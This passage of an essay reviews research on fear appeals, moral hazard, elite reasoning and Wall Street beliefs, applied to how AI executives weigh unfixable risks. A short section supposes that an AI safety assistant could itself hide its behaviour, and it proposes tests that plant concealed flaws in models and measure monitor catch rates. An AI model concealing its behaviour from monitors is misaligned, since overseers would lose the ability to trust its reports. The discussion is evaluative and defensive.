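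The study's most successful intervention for policy support asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse in an experiment with 1,654 American parents, 995 of whom received an AI-written letter presented as coming from 2050, either from a stranger or from their own child. A comparison group read the same content as a plain policy document. Each parent read about one future with weak climate action and one with strong action, so the warning always came with a way to avoid the harm. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to a tree-planting charity.

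The letters also made the good future seem less likely. A vivid description of a fix may remind people how far they are from adopting it and leave them more pessimistic about the overall risk. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory. They also excluded parents who hadn't read about both futures, which left 659 people in the comparison group and 515 and 480 in the letter groups. The remaining letter readers may therefore have been unusually interested.

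### How far this reaches an AI company

Apart from a few tests of messages about AI, this research is about people very unlike the executive. The average participant in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis was 23 years old, and most were deciding whether to do something for their own health. Fear appeals may work less well for dangers that people face together. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, although Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for those subjects.

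A smoker with low self-efficacy may be underestimating his ability to quit, and a good message can correct this. But an executive who doubts that she can make her rivals slow down is probably right, so she needs a commitment from them more than she needs encouragement.

The meta-analysis also found that frightening messages had twice the effect when they asked for a single action (0.43) as when they asked for a repeated one (0.21), so a safety team's memo might do slightly better to request approval for one safeguard than to request lasting restraint. Highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, so the team would probably gain nothing by exaggerating and might lose some trust. Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, note that political scientists study fear as a tool leaders use to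 justify extraordinary measures, and an executive who suspects her team of using fear this way has a reason to discount its evidence.

The least encouraging average effect, −0.11, comes from 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning or fast driving. The true effect could plausibly lie between −0.41 and 0.18, and Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find it reliably different from the effects of other messages. Still, a memo that tells an AI developer her life's work could kill people and asks her to stop is more like those messages than like an advertisement for flu shots.

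## Can offering a fix make people take the risk less seriously?

If an easy fix makes the executive more willing to believe her safety team, it might also make her less cautious. She could accept the 20% estimate, have the monitoring program installed, and then cancel the other precautions her team had planned because she considers the danger handled. This is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a homeowner with fire cover has less reason to prevent fires. Here it means the tendency of one available fix to weaken support for other precautions.

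Most of the experiments on this question are about climate policy, where critics fear that talk of removing carbon dioxide or reflecting sunlight will weaken support for cutting emissions. The experiments have found little sign of this effect among the public. There is less evidence about the people who make climate plans, who may be a bigger concern.

### When relaxing is a mistake

Taking fewer precautions after getting a fix can be reasonable. In *Geoengineering*, Wagner uses the example of seat belts and notes that some riskier driving by people who wear them may be perfectly rational, because driving faster has advantages.

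Suppose the executive is also considering a slower, staged release of the new model, which would halve whatever risk remains. As before, an accident would be a loss of 100. The delay would be a loss of 4. Without the monitoring program, a staged release would lower the risk from 20% to 10%, which is well worth the delay. If the program removes half the risk, a staged release is still worth the delay because it cuts the remaining 10% to 5%. But if the program removes more than 60% of the risk, less than 8% remains, and halving that is no longer worth the delay.

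Now suppose a vendor persuades her that the program removes 90% of the risk, so she drops the staged release. The table shows her actual risk.

| Share of risk the program really removes | Staged release only | Program and staged release | Program only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 7.5% | 15% |

If the vendor is right, she has made a sensible choice. If the program removes only half the risk, she ends up no safer than if she had never heard of it. If it removes only a quarter, she is worse off. Her estimate of the overall risk fell to 2% in all three cases, so a researcher needs to know how well the program works to tell whether she is complacent.

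Economic models show that even sensible people would sometimes put less effort into other measures when a fix is available. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models an economy that can use solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. If geoengineering is certain to continue once it starts, it lowers the price of emitting carbon, and with it the reward for research on green energy and carbon removal. If it might end, its effect on carbon removal changes, because people then have a reason to prepare for losing it.

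### Experiments on carbon removal

In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues surveyed 984 American adults. Some read about carbon removal in general, and others about a particular method, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, power plants that burn crops and bury the carbon, or new forests. People who read about removal in general, the machines, or the power plants felt less threatened by climate change, and those who felt less threatened were less supportive of policies to cut emissions. This pattern was stronger among conservatives.

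Reading about forests did not make people feel less threatened, and it increased conservatives' support for cutting emissions. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, suggests that readers may have seen forests as more natural, or thought they would remove too little carbon to reduce the threat much.

The evidence for moral hazard here is weaker than it sounds. The reduction in support was indirect, through people feeling less threatened, and for some methods an opposing direct effect partly cancelled it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how threatened people felt, so the link between threat and support is a correlation. And it is reasonable to feel somewhat less threatened if carbon removal would work.

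The same four researchers, including Hart and Campbell-Arvai, later ran two more experiments and found mostly no effect. In the first, support may have dropped very slightly, but the result depended on whether they controlled for political ideology. Describing the effects of climate change, such as heat waves and flooding, did make people feel more threatened. In the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), Hart concludes that moral hazard is likely to be very small even when it occurs.

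### A drastic fix can be alarming

A more drastic idea is stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying fine particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and could have serious side effects. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) tested whether learning about it changes how much people do about climate change. They gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, at €1 for 50 kg of carbon dioxide. People bought an average of 4.0 offsets after reading a short text about climate change, 4.2 after a longer one, and 4.6 after one that also described aerosol injection.

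These differences were not statistically significant. After adjusting for people's attitudes and backgrounds, the researchers estimated that reading about aerosols led people to buy about 0.8 more offsets, a statistically significant increase. But Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced messaging about solar geoengineering does not reduce average support for emissions*, object that some of the adjustments used answers people gave after reading the texts. The texts could have influenced those answers and biased the estimate. Merk and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the people who finished the study, mostly because they had rushed through it or answered "don't know" to an important question. The experiment is decent evidence that reading about aerosols didn't lead people to buy fewer offsets, but weaker evidence that it led them to buy more.

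Of those who read about aerosols, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But people who were no more alarmed than before also bought extra offsets, so alarm probably doesn't explain the purchases. Merk and colleagues suggest that people wanted to prevent the climate from getting so bad that anyone would use aerosols. Similarly, if an executive's engineers proposed an emergency switch to shut down all the company's data centres, she might want to do more to make sure nobody ever had to use it.

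Antoan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 2,509 Americans. Some read about aerosol injection, some about cutting emissions, some about both and some about neither. None of the texts significantly changed average support for eight climate policies. But reading about aerosols made people more likely to agree that without emission cuts the world would have to use unproven and harmful technologies (by 0.20 standard deviations), and less likely to think technology could solve the problem without large cuts (by 0.14). The aerosol text also made people slightly more worried about global warming when they read it alone, but had no clear effect on worry when they also read about cutting emissions.

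Participants in these studies could probably guess what the researchers were interested in. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, hid their purpose by having 2,284 Americans read about several unrelated topics, such as abortion and gene editing. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could donate the money. A climate charity received donations from 15.4% of those who read about reflecting sunlight, 14.3% of those who read about cutting emissions and 14.8% of those who read nothing about climate. The texts also had no significant effect on clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax or plans to reduce emissions.

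The researchers could rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people donating. Only about 15% donated, so a 5-point drop would be a loss of about a third of the donors. The experiment is strong evidence against a large moral hazard, but a modest one is still possible.

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner used Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group, with about 340,000 observations. Mentioning geoengineering or carbon removal mostly made no difference to whether people liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. The exceptions involved extreme messages, such as calling geoengineering an excuse by "Big Oil". But liking a page takes very little commitment, and a complacent person could still do it.

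Exaggerating what a fix can do seems riskier. Antoan and colleagues describe an experiment by Raimi and others in which Americans became less supportive of cutting emissions after reading a very optimistic account of aerosol injection that suggested "we wouldn't have to do much more". A more moderate account didn't have this effect. If executives react the same way, a safety team could offer a fix without weakening their support for other precautions, as long as the team is frank about the fix's limits. But the participants in these experiments read a short text about a technology they had no power to use, while an executive who installs a monitoring program can cut something else from her budget.

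### Seat belts and brakes

Drivers sometimes take less care because they feel better protected, which safety researchers call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefits of new car safety rules by driving more dangerously. Later evidence suggests that riskier driving offsets little of the benefit of seat belts. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws. It found that the laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

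In the 1980s the German psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a Munich taxi company that had fitted some of its cars with antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers riding as passengers found that people drove the cars with antilock brakes less carefully. The study covered only one company's drivers, who had a reason to hurry, so the effect may be smaller among other drivers.

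The difference may be that drivers can feel better brakes working and use them to go faster. A seat belt helps only in a crash, which the driver still wants to avoid. If so, a fix that lets the executive release models sooner is more likely to make her careless than one that only limits the damage after an accident.

### People who plan around a fix

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, asked 253 climate researchers to divide an imaginary global budget between cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, removing carbon and reflecting sunlight. Specialists in the last two, the climate-engineering fixes, did not give emission cuts a smaller share than other climate researchers did. Experts also rated aerosol injection as riskier than the public did, with 59% of experts calling the risks very large, compared with 46% of the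 public.

This is mildly reassuring about AI safety researchers, because they also know the weaknesses of their own methods. But about half the experts worked at German institutions, and the main German research programme assesses these technologies without trying to develop them. Staff at an AI company have more to gain than these experts from believing that a fix works.

Planners can also come to depend on a fix without anyone feeling reassured. McLaren (2020) examines what happens when promised carbon removal replaces emission cuts in climate plans and then fails to arrive. Suppose a government needs to eliminate 100 units of emissions. It plans to cut 70 and remove 30 later with machines that nobody has built at that scale. If the machines never work, the government is 30 units short and has lost years in which it could have made the cuts. Surveys of public opinion would not detect this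 problem, because everyone involved may have taken climate change seriously.

Decision makers can withhold a useful fix because they wrongly expect it to make others complacent. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, had groups try to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the "citizens" decided how much to contribute to other measures. Citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less, so they held geoengineering back, although using it would have left everyone better off. In a similar game, Cherry and colleagues, in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, found that players invested more in cutting emissions when they could also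 use solar geoengineering. A safety team may be making the same mistake as the policymakers if it hides an easy measure from its executive for fear that she will drop everything else.

### Fixes that don't breed complacency

None of these experiments tested which features of a fix lead people to admit a danger without relaxing too much, so this is inference. A partial fix seems safer than one presented as complete, because it leaves enough risk for other precautions to be worth having. But it can't be too weak, since in the earlier model of dread, even a free fix had to remove more than a sixth of the risk before the executive would accept the evidence.

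It probably also helps if neglecting the fix has immediate consequences. Suppose the monitoring program pauses the model whenever an alert goes unread for a day. The executive would then have to keep staff working on the problem, and would hear about it often. A program that only stores its alerts would be easier to forget. But a more demanding fix may provoke solution aversion.

The most useful feature may be a known failure rate. If engineers plant 100 examples of bad behaviour and the program catches 50, the executive has a reason not to believe a vendor who promises 90%. Testing can also stop people from relying on a bad idea. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how this happened with ocean iron fertilization, a proposal to store carbon by adding iron to the sea. Critics feared that even researching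 it would create a moral hazard, but more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether it worked, and policymakers and funders turned to other methods.

### Hoping that AI will solve the problem

Some people at AI companies hope that more capable AI will itself solve the safety problem, by doing research that humans are too slow or too few to do. Someone who believes this can fully admit the danger. She might put the risk at 20% if no remedy is found, but at only 2% overall, because she expects AI to find one in time. A government can cut emissions while it waits for carbon removal, but an AI company has to build more capable models to get this fix, so the hope is also an argument against slowing development.

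AI may still be able to help make AI safe, because it can run many experiments at once and people can sometimes check a solution they couldn't have found themselves. But this fix may fail in the cases where it is needed. Suppose 20 of 100 future models would cause a serious accident, and an AI safety assistant judges 80 of the 100 correctly. An assistant that called every model safe would get the same score without preventing any accidents. If the assistant is itself a model that hides its behaviour, its good results on easy cases are weak evidence that it will catch the dangerous ones.

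The hope that AI will solve safety problems is a good reason to worry less about the risk if it rests on tests that the AI could have failed. An executive might say in advance which problems AI has to solve, by when, and what she will do if it doesn't. Her researchers could plant flaws in a set of models, train some of those models to conceal them, and count how many flaws the AI finds and how many false alarms it raises. If it finds few, she should raise her estimate of the overall risk and restore any precautions she had dropped.

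If she responds to every bad result by saying that the next model will do better, it starts to look as if she believes this because it's comforting. She might be right, since AI does improve, but then successive tests should show it catching more of the hidden flaws. It would also be suspicious if she became more confident whenever a delay became more expensive, because the cost of a delay isn't evidence about whether AI can do safety research. Researchers could test for this by showing AI leaders the same results, randomly varying how expensive they say the alternative precautions would be, and checking whether the leaders' estimates change.

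They could also ask her about a competitor. If she trusts her own company's AI to solve the safety problem in time but thinks a rival with equally capable models and an equally good safety team is reckless, she probably isn't relying on the evidence alone.

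## Do experienced leaders reason about risk as survey respondents do?

Most of the experiments tested students, patients and members of online panels. An AI executive has years of practice making decisions, advisers who can check her reasoning, and far more at stake. These could make her more accurate than an ordinary volunteer, but they could also give her firmer opinions and more to defend. Researchers have run experiments on politicians and examined the private finances of Wall Street managers. Both groups made the same kinds of mistakes as other people, although it is less clear whether their mistakes are larger or smaller.

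### Councillors who misread a table

In November 2014, political scientists invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 accepted. Danish councils are responsible for services such as schools and care for the elderly, and councillors often disagree about whether private companies should provide them. The researchers first asked the councillors how strongly they preferred public or private provision. Later, some of them saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school did better.

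The question had one right answer, but finding it took some arithmetic, because the table gave numbers of parents and not percentages. Suppose 168 parents are satisfied with one school and 32 are not, while 300 are satisfied with the other and 100 are not. The second school has more satisfied parents, but the first has the higher rate, 84% against 75%. (These counts are only an illustration, but the percentages match those in the experiment.)

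When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, whatever they thought of private provision. When one school was labelled public and the other private, accuracy depended on whether the correct answer fit the councillor's views. A parallel experiment on road maintenance gave similar results. Among councillors with the strongest views, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures supported those views, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures contradicted them. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens later answered the same questions and showed about as much bias.

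A councillor who knows from experience that private schools do badly might reasonably doubt a table in which they do well. But the councillors only had to say which school did better according to the figures shown, so that experience should not have affected their answers.

A third experiment tested whether more evidence would weaken the influence of councillors' opinions. Councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre using success rates for one, three or five kinds of injury. One centre succeeded in about 83% of cases and the other in about 75%, for every kind of injury. The longer tables seemed to strengthen the influence of opinions, although the researchers had expected the opposite. When the private centre did better, the gap in accuracy between the keenest supporters and opponents of private provision grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. Most of the increase came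 from supporters, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, while opponents changed little. The pattern was similar when the public centre did better, but it could have been due to chance. Among citizens, the length of the table made no clear difference.

So the extra evidence mainly helped people who already liked its conclusion, though it did not clearly make anyone less accurate. The longer tables also gave councillors more arithmetic without making the answer more obvious. In the electric-shock experiments, clearer evidence did reduce the bias. If executives react the same way, a safety team may do better to present one result that is hard to misread than five that need interpretation.

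The councillors were not judging a danger, but the experiment is still relevant to the costly-rule memo. Figures that favour a private company are also an argument for outsourcing, so a councillor who opposes outsourcing has a reason to misread them. An executive who opposes an inspection law has the same sort of reason to misread a safety test.

### Members of parliament, gambles and failing programmes

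In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested more senior politicians on a wider range of mistakes. They interviewed several hundred members of parliament (MPs) face to face in Belgium, Canada and Israel and gave them policy problems to solve on tablets and laptops, as two of the researchers explain in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018). Several thousand citizens answered the same questions online.

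In one problem, MPs and citizens chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a public health crisis. In the classic version, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Researchers can describe the first programme as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die, which means the same thing. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports that 41% of MPs chose the gamble when the wording emphasised gains, and 80% when it emphasised losses. Among citizens, the share rose from 36% to 71%.

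The wording evidently swayed MPs despite their experience in office. An executive may likewise be more tempted to gamble on having no accident if a safety team describes the inspection law as a certain loss of a year than if the team describes what the law would protect.

Another problem concerned a government loan programme that had cost $500 million and recovered either $450 million or $300 million. Officials wanted another $100 million to extend it. An estimated 84% of MPs and 71% of citizens voted for the extension. Sheffer and colleagues attribute this to the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what one has already put into it.

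However, the officials in the story also forecast that the extension would pay back its own $100 million cost and recover all the unrecovered losses. Anyone who believed them should have voted yes regardless of past losses. MPs may therefore have voted yes more often than citizens because they trust officials' forecasts more. If past losses had motivated the yes votes, a larger loss should have increased support, but support in both groups was slightly lower when the loss was $200 million than when it was $50 million.

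The groups were closer on the remaining problems. When choosing between two economic plans, 67% of MPs and 64% of citizens preferred whichever one the researchers had described as the current policy, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also asked whether to build a community centre soon for $10 million or wait two years for a larger budget. On average, MPs wanted about $14.3 million before they would wait, and citizens about $14.6 million. MPs answered this question more consistently, though having an interviewer in the room may have helped them concentrate. The researchers set aside contradictory answers from about 30% of the MPs and half of the citizens.

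Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are "as or more subject to common choice anomalies". The results support "as subject" well, but "more subject" depends heavily on the loan problem, whose result has another explanation.

### What happens when researchers pool the comparisons

Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected 26 studies that ran the same experiment on members of the public and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. If elites reason differently, a change in the question should affect their answers differently from the public's. Kertzer compared the two groups' responses to such changes 162 times and, after allowing for the number of tests, found a significant difference in only 19 comparisons (12%).

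The similarity Kertzer found between elites and the public is weaker support than it appears for applying the climate and health experiments to leaders. In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found that most of the experiments he analyzed had not clearly influenced either group. Only 28 of the effects were statistically significant among the public and only 30 among elites. Two groups that both ignore a message will look alike, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to a message that worked. Where both groups had responded, the size of the response differed significantly in 63% of cases.

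That figure is probably too high for experiments in general. Selecting experiments with clear effects favours those with large or precise samples, which can also detect small differences between groups, and those whose effects chance has exaggerated. Two groups can also respond by different amounts while moving in the same direction. But many of the elite samples were small, so the original 12% probably misses some real differences. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for. Some of the differences also look important. In one experiment, members of the public thought voters would reject candidates who supported political violence, whereas elites thought, if anything, that violence might help a candidate.

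Guntermann and Lenz also compared how elites and the public answered when researchers had not tried to influence them. The answers were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87 out of a possible 1. There were exceptions, such as a study in which the two groups made very different decisions about a situation abroad.

A reasonable first guess is therefore that leaders show the same effects as the public, but the size of those effects may differ. Kertzer's elites also worked in politics and government, so his results are weaker evidence about people who run companies.

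### Did Wall Street believe its own story?

These experiments show that leaders can misjudge evidence, but they don't show whether a leader who plays down a danger in public believes what she says, and her words alone can't settle that. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at what people did with their own money.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans and sold investors a share of the repayments, a business called securitisation. House prices in 20 large American urban areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that the managers who handled these loans had seen the crash coming and kept selling because their bonuses depended on it.

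A manager's behaviour at work can't show whether this is true, since her bonus gives her a reason to sell the loans whatever she believes. Her decisions about her own housing are more revealing. If she expects prices to collapse, she has good reason to sell a spare home or put off buying a bigger one, and her employer doesn't pay her to do otherwise. A manager who was hiding her fears should therefore have been confident at work but careful at home, while one who was sincerely mistaken should have been confident in both places.

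Cheng and colleagues took 400 mid-level managers from the 2006 registration list of the industry's main conference and traced their property deals through public records. They compared the managers with 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The table gives yearly averages for 2004 to 2006, when prices were rising fastest.

| Per 100 homeowners each year | Bought an extra home or moved to a more expensive one | Sold a home without replacing it |
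|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| Financial analysts | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Lawyers | 6.6 | 3.8 |

The managers were buying more and selling less than the others, the opposite of what people who foresaw a crash would do. Many of the yearly differences are not statistically significant, but the managers clearly bought more than the analysts in 2005. They were also especially keen buyers in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. Over the whole decade, their property deals did significantly worse than those of either comparison group.

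The managers may just have been spending their bonuses, as the average income of those buying a home rose by more than a third during the boom. But the analysts' incomes rose too, though by less. The managers also sold many of their new homes soon after prices fell, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last. Some may have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against housebuilders' shares, although Cheng and colleagues point out that it was hard to insure against a fall in house prices.

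So the typical manager probably did not secretly expect disaster. A few might have, and the average would not necessarily show it. We also cannot learn much from the managers' own homes about how they viewed the riskiest loans, which went to much poorer borrowers.

Ruling out that the managers concealed what they knew does not establish motivated reasoning, because honest and careful people could also have missed the crash. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't identify why the managers were unaware. They note that bad incentives can distort what people believe as well as what they say, so bonuses may have mattered even if nobody was lying. In an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that property lawyers did better in their own home deals than the managers did. This hints that people who understood property but did not sell mortgage investments could judge the market better,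 though luck or local knowledge could also explain the result.

Managers at firms whose share prices did worst in the crisis also did especially badly with their own homes. Bénabou's theory of groupthink would predict this if the managers had absorbed their firms' optimism. But they may also have been more likely to lose their jobs and have to sell at a bad time.

The absence of a fix can't explain why the managers failed to protect themselves, because each of them could easily have avoided buying a second home. But at work, the fix meant giving up a profitable business. If managers found it hard to accept the danger at home while ignoring it at work, the cost to the firm could also have kept them from protecting themselves.

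The same test would be harder to apply to AI, because private choices reveal more about people's beliefs when they can avoid the danger alone. An executive who feared a disaster that would harm everyone could not escape it by selling her house, so keeping the house would reveal little about what she believes. Selling her shares in the company would not be clear evidence either, because she might need the money.

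### Managers who would rather not hear

An executive can only judge a danger sensibly if her staff tell her about it, and some managers discourage them. Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found in 2014 that managers who doubted their ability to do the job were less willing to hear about problems. In a field study, these managers asked their staff for input less often, and their staff spoke up less. When the researchers lowered some people's confidence as managers in an experiment, those people asked for less input and thought less of an employee who offered it. The researchers blame defensiveness, since a manager who fears she isn't up to the job may take any reported problem as further proof.

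This doubt differs from the kind studied in research on fear appeals, where people doubt that they can carry out a particular action. An insecure executive might resist a memo even if it came with an easy fix, because the fix might imply that she should have thought of it herself. She might find the no-fix memo less threatening if it said that no company knows how to correct the behaviour, since the failure wouldn't be hers. Fast and his colleagues did not test either possibility, but both suggest that a fix could affect how executives respond partly through what it implies about the person who lacked one.

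Staff who raise a concern may get a better hearing if they also suggest what to do. The fictional scientist Dr Wilson gained a little credibility on two of four topics when he added a modest proposal to his newspaper piece. But he was writing for strangers, and a boss may see an employee who proposes a solution as either helpful or taking over.

Some managers turn this into a rule and tell workers to bring them solutions, not problems. This can save time on complaints that workers could easily have handled themselves, but it also filters out problems that nobody can yet solve. Suppose engineers at the executive's company find ten faults in a model and know how to correct six. Under the rule, the executive hears only about those six. She may well conclude that her engineers can correct whatever they find, although the four faults she hasn't heard about may be the most dangerous.

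She also loses remedies that others could have supplied. If the engineers had reported all ten faults, colleagues in other teams might have solved two of the remaining four. She would then know about the two faults that still had no remedy, and could delay the release or pay for research. Under the rule, engineers may also be tempted to attach a weak remedy just to get a hearing, or to understate a fault so that the remedy seems to fit.

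In a company that expects staff to bring a solution with every problem, a memo that describes a danger without offering a fix never reaches the executive. She might be willing to believe it, and an outsider who heard her call the danger manageable could easily mistake her ignorance for denial. A safer rule would be to welcome suggestions but require staff to report serious problems whether or not they have a remedy.

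### Stakes, accountability and control

The executive has more to gain or lose than most people in these experiments. Larger stakes give her a reason to be careful and pay for better tests, but they may not make her judgment more accurate. The Wall Street managers misjudged the market even with their own homes at stake, and much larger rewards for accuracy usually failed to reduce wishful thinking about shocks and losses. The executive also has reasons for both caution and speed, since an accident might ruin her company one day, while delaying a model would reduce its income this year. The politicians in the experiments faced neither consequence because their decisions were hypothetical.

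Leaders also have to answer for their decisions, which might make them more careful. When Sheffer and colleagues told MPs that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote on the loan programme, support for the extension fell from 86% to 81%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Biased by Design?*, a summary of research comparing politicians with the public, reports that politicians were more resistant to attempts to reduce their biases and more likely to double down on their beliefs. People who must defend a position in public may get better at defending it without getting better at checking whether it is true.

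The effect of a fix probably depends on whether leaders are punished for knowing about a danger or for ignoring it. In the earlier model of dread, a cheap fix made accepting the evidence better for the executive, with a total loss of 16, than denying it, with a loss of 20. If a court would impose a further loss of 50 after an accident because her records showed that she had known about the danger, accepting the evidence would add an expected loss of 5, since a 10% risk of an accident remains even with the fix. Her total would rise to 21, making denial the better choice. Laws that punish leaders only for what they knew can therefore undo the benefit of a good fix. If the court instead imposed the 50 on executives who had ignored the evidence, her expected loss would be 30 from denying it and still 16 from accepting it.

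She also has more control over the fix. A voter who believes a climate forecast can't introduce a carbon tax, but the executive can have the monitoring program installed within weeks. She can act on the truth, which should make the danger less frightening. But control also makes her responsible. Once she admits that the danger is real, her staff can ask why she hasn't acted, whereas nobody expects a voter to stop global warming. The Danish councillors had real power over outsourcing, yet they misread the figures about as often as citizens who had none. Since they knew the figures were fictitious, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have read more carefully before signing a contract.

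She also controls only her own company. She resembles a patient with a treatable disease when her company can reduce a danger alone, but some dangers require an agreement between companies or governments. She has less power over those than her title suggests, and may be more like the workers who had to go back to the office during the pandemic.

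## Do AI executives and lab staff deny the risks they cannot fix?

Several safety staff at AI companies have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, even though many safety staff say that nobody knows how to control the systems they expect to build. This counts against the hypothesis that people usually deny dangers they can't fix. Other statements by AI leaders fit the hypothesis better, but they also have other plausible explanations.

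### Admitting a danger without a fix

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

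Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have "nothing that can robustly align them". He also said that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. We would expect the opposite if executives denied the danger because they had the most to lose from a slowdown.

It isn't clear whether Hubinger's figure is his estimate of the risk without proper safeguards or his overall estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, describes it as the first and notes that Hubinger considers current risks low. The post itself doesn't state that condition. If the figure already accounts for the safeguards he expects, his estimate without them must be at least as high, so he isn't denying the risk on either reading.

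However, neither Marks nor Hubinger thinks the situation is hopeless. Marks says he works on safety because he hopes to make extinction less likely. He wrote that the nearest thing to a plan is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. The two men are perhaps more like doctors looking for a treatment than patients with an untreatable disease. Their cases show that people can admit a danger that has no proven fix, but not that people can admit one they have no hope of fixing.

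Coxon's job was to train models, not to make them safe, so his own work gave him less of a remedy to believe in, but he was hopeful too. *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, translates his whole thread. In it he said he was optimistic about the potential for coordination, and that warning signs such as a recent AI cyberattack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a speed limit. He doubted that the world was on track to stop a global race, and thought this might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

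Some readers still wanted more of a remedy, including Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune. She complained that Coxon had not explained what people were supposed to do about the danger. Most people could neither negotiate a speed limit nor impose a ban. Her objection that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next does not deny that the danger is real.

### A request for tools that don't exist

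*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI employees published in July, is a larger counterexample. It affirms "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, and says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow development deliberately across the industry. An early version of the website listed 1,171 signers, and the number had passed 1,300 by September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

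The signers were asking for a way to slow AI, though, so the statement doesn't show what they would have said if they had thought slowing it was impossible. It also asked little of their employers. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signers did not call for anyone to slow down immediately, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Employees at those two companies probably risked little by signing.

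A proposal can also lead people to speak up by showing them that others agree. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". An engineer might have kept quiet about the danger only because she didn't want to be the first on her team to raise it. The proposal would have made it easier for her to speak without changing what she believed, and its value as a fix would hardly have mattered.

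We know much less about the employees who did not sign. Some may think the danger is small, while others may distrust the US government, prefer a stronger measure or never sign petitions.

### Amodei's three essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published three long essays in 2026 that seem to fit the hypothesis better. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and in particular believing that doom is inevitable, which he called "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". But he also described AI as a serious challenge to civilisation and said that the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully, so the danger he accepted was one that people could overcome.

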